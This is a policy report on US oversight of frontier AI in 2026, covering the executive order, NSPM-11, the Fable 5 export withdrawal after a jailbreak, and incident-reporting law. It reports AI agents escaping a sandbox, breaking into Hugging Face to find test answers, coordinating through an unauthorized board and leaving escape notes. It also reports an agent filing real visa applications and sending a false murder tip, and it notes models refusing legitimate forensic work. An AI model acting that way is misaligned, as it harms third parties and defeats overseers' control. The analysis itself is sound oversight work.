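Anthropic and the government stayed in contact during the dispute. By its own account, Anthropic communicated frequently with several agencies about Mythos and spent its own money on securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the contract talks collapsed. After Lin's August ruling, Anthropic said it was still focused on "working productively with the government",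 according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). There is no public example of the company withholding a security finding because of the dispute.

The effect on other companies is harder to measure. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. They had some grounds for concern. In his memorandum, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. A developer's lawyer who read the memorandum might well advise engineers not to voice doubts about a military project.

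Still, the employees' brief was a prediction, and some later evidence counts against it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI test their models. But CAISI is a civilian office, so these agreements are weak evidence of how frank the companies would be with the Pentagon about their models' faults.

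## The June 2026 orders that gave the NSA a central role

After Anthropic's voluntary briefings about Mythos in the spring of 2026, President Trump signed two documents in early June that were meant to make such contacts more regular. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to let the government test their most capable hacking models before outside partners get them. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) tells the defense and intelligence agencies to work more closely with AI companies. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced a developer to withdraw two models, but it didn't use either document to do so.

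### How the executive order works

Section 3 of the order deals with unreleased models. According to the text that the White House published, the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of how well a model can hack. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model, and design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework would work like this:

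1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA Director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others at the Pentagon.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
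4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before even a restricted release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its Glasswing partners on April 7, so under this framework the government could have had the model from about March 8, around the time the company began its own tests. A May draft of the order allowed 90 days. To give the government 90 days from March 8, Anthropic would have had to keep the model from its partners until early June, a serious delay in an industry that replaces its models every few months.

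Developers would hand over unreleased models under "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The order leaves the details to the agencies and the companies, and it does not require any particular limit on use. Such a limit may matter most to a developer dealing with the NSA, because it could stop the agency from turning what it learns in a test into a tool for breaking into foreign networks.

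Section 3 also includes a promise to the industry that the section cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory system of licenses or permits for developing or releasing AI models. The promise covers only section 3 and does not change the government's powers under other laws.

The order does not specify what happens if the tests reveal a serious danger. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order gives them no new power to delay a release and does not instruct the NSA to warn other agencies. Commerce has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. It is also unclear how the threshold applies to a dangerous model with strong safeguards, since the tests measure capability.

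Section 2(d) dealt with the flaws that such models find. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse would keep several organizations from scanning the same software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which ones need patches first. This might help because Anthropic alone expected to report thousands of serious flaws found by Mythos, far more than the maintainers of a small software project could check by hand.

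### What NSPM-11 asks of the agencies

According to Government Executive (2026), NSPM-11 reflected a growing belief in the White House that security agencies were adopting AI too slowly. Much of the memorandum covers buying and using models, but several parts affect what the agencies learn from developers.

Under section 4(c), the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the DNI and the NSA Director, working through the AI Security Center, must form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. For these partnerships, the White House listed threat intelligence sharing, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, and research that companies cannot do alone. A developer that finds a suspicious group of accounts could ask the NSA whether it recognizes the people behind them, and the NSA could warn a company that a foreign service was trying to recruit one of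 its engineers. The memorandum permits this help but does not guarantee it to any company.

Section 4(e) directs the DNI to prioritize collecting and analyzing information about foreign AI that threatens US security or competitiveness. This intelligence could help officials judge a developer's warning. For example, a warning about a new hacking capability is more urgent if China already has a model with the same ability. The section also directs the State Department to plan how to share the DNI's findings with allies, but it has no similar instruction for sharing them with US developers, who would have to rely on the partnerships under section 4(c).

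The memorandum also calls for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. The reserve could help agencies that receive a technical warning they cannot interpret. The published text does not specify who would join, whether members would hold clearances, or how the government would handle conflicts of interest. Many of the best-qualified people work for developers, so an agency might ask one company's engineer to assess a competitor's model.

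Section 3(b) could work against this cooperation. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which US personnel depend. A company in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon could therefore lose its government work.

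Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, including for testing and for threat intelligence sharing. They must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The exception allows for cases where the government needs information from a company it no longer wants as a supplier. But the agency decides whether to grant a waiver, so the company cannot count on keeping the relationship.

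NSPM-11 also replaced Biden's NSM-25. The published text drops the 30-day rule for sharing test results with CAISI's predecessor, and mentions neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department. CAISI's testers and the NSA could still compare results through CAISI's interagency taskforce, but without that written requirement to share them.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, later promised that people would "double-, triple-check" the agency's use of AI for compliance with the law, Defense One reported.

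The memorandum set two main deadlines, 90 and 120 days after June 5:

| Deadline | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| September 3 | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems; issue a classified annex; plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range |
| October 3 | Form the section 4(c) partnerships; take first steps toward the expert reserve; speed up purchases of new models; write a joint AI security strategy; submit standard methods for testing AI |

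The public could not easily check much of this work. The annex is classified, and White House officials had to review the security strategy and testing methods before any publication. The warning about distillation that the NSA, CISA and the FBI published on September 8 is the kind of help section 4(c) describes, but the agencies could have produced it without any new partnerships.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

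On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released two new models. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went on general sale. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against use in hacking.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had so far provided only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak.

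The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and provides it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who described the jailbreak as enabling "operability of a cyber weapon". In this account, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

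Anthropic at first described the result as a few minor flaws that were already known. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But the company reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also said that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

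If Anthropic's comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. The comparison is specific enough for others to check, although the company had an interest in the outcome. But it does not fully address the government's worry. Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so an official might reasonably fear that a jailbreak that unlocked a harmless ability could lead to another that unlocked a dangerous ability.

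Earlier test results favor Anthropic on this point. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic says that CAISI later tested both the safeguards in place on June 12 and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government has not published enough evidence to support Sacks's "cyber weapon" description.

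The episode shows how a warning can reach people with the power to act and still be hard to judge. Officials learned of the jailbreak and acted within three days of the release, but when Anthropic had to withdraw its models, it had no written account of their concern to respond to.

### Whether using an AI model is an export

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the letter the first known use of export control powers on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

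Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a license for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the usual public comments. Export rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule explains how an export order could apply to Anthropic's own employees in San Francisco.

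Whether it could also apply to Fable's ordinary users is much less certain. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, but never receive the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that such use is hard to call a "release" of technology. The Bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

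Commerce could reply that foreign companies copy models through distillation, so access to a model's answers is partly access to the technology. The article compares this with ordinary software, whose source code engineers can sometimes reconstruct from the version that runs on a computer. The rules on deemed exports do not cover that version, so the possibility of copying something with great effort has not been enough to trigger them in the past.

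Before Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal basis was plausible on its face. He suggested that answers that help someone develop hacking tools might themselves be controlled technology. The letter, however, targeted the models rather than particular answers. The clearest weakness in the government's case is that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users from a limited group of countries, including China and Russia, while the order applied to foreigners from every country.

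In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely, another sign that existing law may be insufficient. At least one company sued over the letter on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which makes a court ruling less likely.

R Street Institute objected on practical grounds, arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track a machine by its serial number, but a model's users can be anywhere. Anthropic's response partly supports this criticism. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans, so Americans also lost access to the model under an order about foreigners.

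### How access returned

Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, according to Defense One. The government had cut off a hacking model for staff it expected to be among those who understood such models best.

On June 26, Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to approved organizations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described them as more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The new letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also let foreign employees of Anthropic and of those organizations use the model without a license. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and customers got it back the next day.

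Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming, so some customers now get the weaker model for harmless work.

The company also made several promises to the government:

- Designated agencies would get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and Anthropic staff would work beside the testers.
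- Anthropic would quickly notify officials of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- Agencies would see its threat intelligence reports before publication.
- It would join the new clearinghouse and set aside computing power for government tests and research.

These promises cover much more than the executive order, which does not deal with jailbreaks or threat intelligence reports. They also come from one company, which made them to settle a dispute, and they do not automatically apply to its competitors.

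Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began work on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique. With a shared scale, officials could have asked Anthropic and Amazon for separate scores on June 12 and seen exactly where the two disagreed, but a scale does not determine who makes the final decision when they disagree.

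### What the agencies delivered under the order

The clearinghouse was due on July 2. The White House (2026) announced it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, and by then it had begun receiving and ranking reports of flaws. Officials did not give a starting date, so the agencies may have met the deadline without announcing it, or missed it by up to 12 days.

The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that Gold Eagle was housed in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. Data protection matters because a collection of unfixed flaws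 in banks and power companies would be valuable to any foreign spy service.

In mid-August, CISA and the Treasury released software that partly answered the last question. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, and the reports that meet CISA's standards then become cases in the agency's established disclosure system. This could help with the large number of AI-generated reports, many of which may describe the same flaw in different words.

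Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything, and nobody has to report to it. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concluded that Gold Eagle's success would depend on whether companies trusted it enough to share what they found. One reason for caution was that the main federal law protecting companies that share cyber threat information was then due to expire on September 30, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* pointed out in July.

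The classified tests and the voluntary framework were due on August 1. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House disclosed it had discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that by August 5, lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

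At the end of August, it was still unclear whether the program was fully running. Kosiba talked about "a lot of conversations" with frontier developers but did not say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model.

By then the White House had told major developers that the program would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The exclusion spares smaller companies and researchers some trouble, but it is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot withdraw weights it has published, so testing before release would be especially useful for open-weight models.

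### The NSA's unpublicized review of unreleased models

By July, the government was influencing who could use new models. OpenAI announced that it would limit new models to trusted partners in response to government requests, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of a CNBC story. CNBC also reported that the White House might get a decisive say over which partners could join programs such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approved or rejected releases, and said that cooperation was voluntary and the companies made the decisions.

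On December 6, however, VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the arrangement in some ways resembled "a secret regulatory regime".

The article does not name the models, the developers or its sources. It also does not date the decisions, so Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could be among the "several". It is unclear what "rejected" means. The NSA might have told a company that a model was too dangerous to release, which would come close to the licensing that the order disclaims. Or officials might have asked for better safeguards and a few more weeks, as in ordinary testing.

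The July denial and VandeHei's account can both be accurate. If an NSA official asks a company to hold back a model and the company agrees, the company has formally made the decision. Administration officials also asked developers that autumn to pause some cryptography research, again without a public legal order. A company that had seen Anthropic lose two models in one evening might not feel free to refuse such requests.

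### Skill, secrecy and pressure

VandeHei argued that the NSA is the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to attack top models in tests and to handle an encryption crisis. The argument is strong for hacking, because the NSA's job includes breaking into well-defended networks. Its experts can tell whether a model's exploit would work against a real target or only in an exercise. They can also keep tests that no developer has seen and compare a model's methods with those of foreign hackers. In May, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

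"Only" goes too far, though. CAISI has tested Fable 5's safeguards. The Energy Department knows far more about nuclear weapons than the NSA does, and biology is not the NSA's specialty either. Himes himself wanted the Commerce Department to keep a role in AI policy. CAISI's lack of staff is a better reason to give it more money than to leave all the testing to an intelligence agency, particularly one that may want to exploit the flaws a model finds.

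Expertise also helps only if decision-makers use it. The Commerce Department sent the June 12 letter, and neither side relied on an NSA assessment of the jailbreak in its public case.

The case for secrecy is partly sound. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass, and foreign governments could learn which attacks most worried the NSA. In a column, Semafor argued that the main value of early access is a head start on new attack and defense capabilities, which the government would want to keep private, and that AI safety is too immature for the government to be hiding a reliable way to certify models.

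Critics replied that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. The comparison is imperfect, since a published crash test does not help an enemy. But the government could keep its test questions secret and publish the rules, including who can ask for a delay, how long it can last and how a company can challenge it. CAISI used private tasks to evaluate DeepSeek's model but published its methods and scores. Without similar information about the NSA's reviews, Congress cannot easily tell whether the agency treats all developers alike, or whether a delay is due to a real danger or a dispute with the White House.

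The scheme is also only partly voluntary. The government is a large customer, NSPM-11 directs agencies to drop companies that repeatedly depart from its policies, and Commerce has shown it can remove a model from the market overnight. Bove noted that Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, had reasons beyond its federal contracts to avoid open hostility with the administration.

Such pressure may bring the NSA more models to test, but it could make companies less frank about them. Under the order, the process starts when a developer asks whether its model qualifies. A company that expects an indefinite delay if its model qualifies has a reason to ask late, or to avoid running the tests that would raise the question.

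Even in its June 12 protest, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise concluded that if the government wants to control whether frontier models are available, Congress will have to set the standards and the procedure.

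## AI agent incidents and the plan for incident reporting, July to December 2026

The June 2026 executive order covers models that developers plan to release. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into another company's systems during testing. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that carried out most of the break-in. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that its agents had filed 20 visa applications on the department's website. In both cases, the company took longer to find out what its agents had done than to tell others about it.

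### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests and put the models in a sandbox, a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. Avcioglu (2026) reported that the models ran code on Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

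The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and reported it to law enforcement before publishing its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company could tell that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model it was or whose.

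The US government therefore first heard about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which called the FBI. Nothing in Hugging Face's account ruled out a foreign intelligence service. An NSA analyst who saw the report that week might well have started looking for a culprit in China or Russia, although the evidence was in OpenAI's logs.

OpenAI's staff found traces of the escape in those logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19. The company contacted Hugging Face around July 20 and announced its responsibility on July 21. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The spokesperson named no agency, and OpenAI has not published the date it first contacted the authorities, so it is unclear whether the NSA or the Pentagon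 heard from OpenAI before the public did.

OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company realized its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had published its disclosure. Both accounts could be true if the disclosure prompted OpenAI to search its logs. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters story but did not say what they were.

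By May 26, 46 days before the intrusion began, models under test had used a software flaw to reach the open internet, and an internal team noticed, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI conceded in its August 26 technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the company's servers as early as May 13, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed the evidence stressed that this probing did not appear to have led to a breach.

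The May 26 finding would have interested the NSA even if nothing else had happened, because it showed that an unreleased model could get past a leading developer's containment. The finding came a week before President Trump signed the June order. There is no public sign that OpenAI told any agency about it at the time.

Part of the problem was the amount of data. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data these produced. Hugging Face had a similar problem on a smaller scale, with more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. It used AI for this too, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack code because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model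 that it could run on its own machines.

### The visa applications

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. Anthropic found these cases by scanning roughly 141,000 test transcripts, but the scan missed a separate batch, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026). Anthropic came across that batch in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates models, and found another break-in, which had happened in January.

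Anthropic then searched for less serious cases, including tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access. In late September it found that its agents had been using government websites in ways the company had not intended. One of its models had filed one visa application in May and 19 in August through the public form on the State Department's site (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department said it had processed none of them and that the model had not hacked its systems.

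PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August filings to 2025, which would make the delay more than a year. But MeriTalk (2026), citing The New York Times, places all 20 filings between May and August 2026.

Anthropic told the State Department about the incidents on Thursday, October 8, and published a report late the next day. By then it had also informed the White House and every agency involved, according to the report, as quoted in Sky TG24's *Modello IA di Anthropic invia falsa segnalazione su omicidio irrisolto* (2026). Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were. It also did not name the government sites, at the request of those affected, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

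According to Anthropic, one model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form but could not get it to work, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. The company did not identify the agency. In another case, during a test on July 18, a model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The tip site's spam filter caught it before detectives saw it.

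These incidents did little damage, but they are a useful test of notification because the affected organizations were part of government and do not seem to have noticed anything. A handful of incomplete forms is easy to overlook on a busy public website. A foreign intelligence service could use agents in much the same way to flood the visa system with false applications, so the State Department had reason to want to know what such forms looked like.

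### Where the time went

| | Break-in at Hugging Face | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier signs | May 13 and May 26 | None reported |
| Event | July 11 to 13 | One in May, 19 in August |
| The developer discovers it | July 18 or 19 | Late September |
| The government learns of it | By July 16, from Hugging Face; later from OpenAI, on a date not made public | October 8, from Anthropic |
| The developer publishes it | July 21 | October 9 |

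OpenAI took about a week to discover the break-in and two or three more days to announce it. Anthropic took about four months to discover the May visa application and at least three weeks to discover the latest one. It then took a week or two to tell the State Department. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic found the false tip on September 28, 72 days after the test, and told the police nine days later.

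A rule that requires a report within a set number of hours of discovery would therefore have saved little time. Anthropic might have told Philadelphia about a week sooner, but it would still have been more than two months late. To shorten the longer delay, before discovery, a developer has to check its agents' activity during a test or soon afterward. Outsiders can sometimes do this checking, as Wiedermann-Moeller did, but they see only the traces that agents leave on public sites.

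OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider. Other agencies' sites may have had similar interactions that nobody has found yet.

### What state law required

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by policy researchers Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien (2026), says that no federal rule required developers to report incidents involving models they use internally. Some states have reporting laws. The most important in 2026 was California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1 and covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order.

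In 2025, Jacobs (2025), in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, described the duty as covering autonomous cyberattacks and models that behave deceptively. The definition in the statute is much narrower. A "critical safety incident" is one of these:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
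- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example through a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

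A developer must report such an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. This could be the FBI, which is part of the intelligence community.

The visa applications fall far short of the definition, and the Hugging Face incident does not fit it easily. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. The agents set up an unauthorized message board to coordinate, which arguably subverted OpenAI's controls, but OpenAI could respond that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Covino and colleagues concluded that the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois.

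The clause about stolen weights leaves the larger gap for intelligence agencies. If a Chinese spy quietly copied a model's weights, nobody would be hurt at the time, so the clause would not require the developer to report the theft. The NSA would probably want to know about such a theft more than almost any other incident.

Even when California receives a report, the federal government may not see it, because SB 53 allows the emergency office and the state attorney general to share reports with the federal government but does not require them to. The largest developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. These summaries could contain early warnings, but they also go to the state rather than the federal government.

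New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and requires reports to go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It does not require reports to go to a defense or intelligence agency. Its main requirements take effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to either incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the amended act borrows much of that law's approach to incidents.

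If the laws had applied, OpenAI would have met both deadlines, since it announced the break-in two or three days after discovering it. Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police nine days after discovery, which would have met California's deadline but missed New York's.

### The federal rule for critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a better route for getting incident reports to the Pentagon. Under the law, CISA must require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA must make the information available to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it. For military suppliers, these include the Pentagon, which is the agency in charge of that sector.

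The duty to report begins only when a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed one in April 2024 but missed the original deadline of October 2025, and by then it was aiming for May 2026. The rule would put the duty on the organization that suffers an incident. Hugging Face might have to report a break-in, if the company were large or important enough to qualify, but OpenAI would not have to report that its agents had caused it. OpenAI might have to report damage to its own systems, since the agents had also moved through its research network. But the law was written for attacks by outsiders, and a company's lawyers could argue about how it applies to the company's own software.

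| Law | Deadline for a report | Recipient | Would it reach a defense or intelligence agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office; for urgent cases, an appropriate authority | Only if the state passes it on, or the developer takes an urgent case to the FBI |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Only if the state passes it on |
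| CIRCIA (federal), once the final rule takes effect | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | CISA | Probably, because CISA must share reports with appropriate agencies |

A standard contract clause also requires the Pentagon's suppliers to tell it within 72 hours about cyber incidents that affect sensitive defense information or their ability to provide critical support. Many frontier developers have Pentagon contracts, but agents escaping from a separate research network would not necessarily trigger this requirement.

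### Federal moves against state laws

The Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress want one national AI policy instead of many state laws. Jacobs reported that Senator Ted Cruz has called a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic". In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposed federal law that would override many of them.

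An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress or the courts can override one, and neither appears to have struck down SB 53's incident reporting requirements. California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, despite federal pressure.

If Congress overrode the state laws, the defense and intelligence agencies would lose few incident reports, because those reports go to the states. They could lose warnings from employees, though. SB 53 protects some employees who take their concerns to federal authorities, and a broad federal law might remove that protection without replacing it.

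SB 53 contains a less drastic solution. The emergency office may let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead, if that standard is at least as strict. A developer could then send a single report to the federal government, but no such standard currently exists.

### Employees as a channel

A developer's staff may know about a danger long before its managers decide to report it. In the OpenAI case, some of the most useful details came from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. They said that an agent had left notes that seemed to be instructions for future agents on escaping OpenAI's restrictions, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether either was linked to the break-in. It did not identify the sources as employees, but they evidently had inside knowledge. Covino and colleagues noted that press reports also suggested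 someone had warned OpenAI that its training methods could lead to such an incident.

Leaking to a reporter is a poor way to warn the NSA. The reporter may take weeks to confirm the information and will leave out technical details that an analyst needs, and a foreign government can read the story too. An employee with a warning needs an official to report it to and some protection from being fired for reporting it.

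SB 53 has filled part of the gap in whistleblower protection that O'Brien and colleagues described in 2024. A developer covered by the law may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law, and may not use contracts to stop them. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and keep them informed of its response.

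But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably protect the head of a team that tests models for dangerous abilities. An engineer who came across strange entries in a log might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. That law is little help if the behavior is dangerous but legal. SB 53's employee protection does not cover outside testers who are not employees.

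Federal protection for whistleblowers at an AI company depends on the company's contracts. 10 U.S.C. § 4701 protects a Pentagon contractor's employees from reprisals for reporting, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report it to Congress, an inspector general or certain Pentagon officials. The section excludes the intelligence agencies, which have separate rules for their contractors' employees. Congress has considered protecting AI workers in general but does not appear to have passed a law that does so.

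None of these laws sets up an office at the NSA or under the DNI that an AI company's employee would naturally call. An official who gets an unexpected call from an engineer may have no quick way to check what the engineer says, since the evidence is usually on the company's computers.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House accord, which MeriTalk calls the White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities. (The administration calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.) Trump has called the accord "morally binding". *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, described it as a voluntary agreement under which the industry would effectively police itself.

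The White House has since added deadlines. On December 3, it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop their own models, are not among the six companies.

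Auditors could help with the slowest part of both incidents by checking whether a company was reading its agents' logs. Anthropic found its January break-in while preparing records for METR, which suggests that the prospect of outside review can make a company check its records more carefully. How much this helps the NSA or the Pentagon depends on whether auditors may report their findings to the government or only to the company that pays them.

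### The Super Intelligence Force

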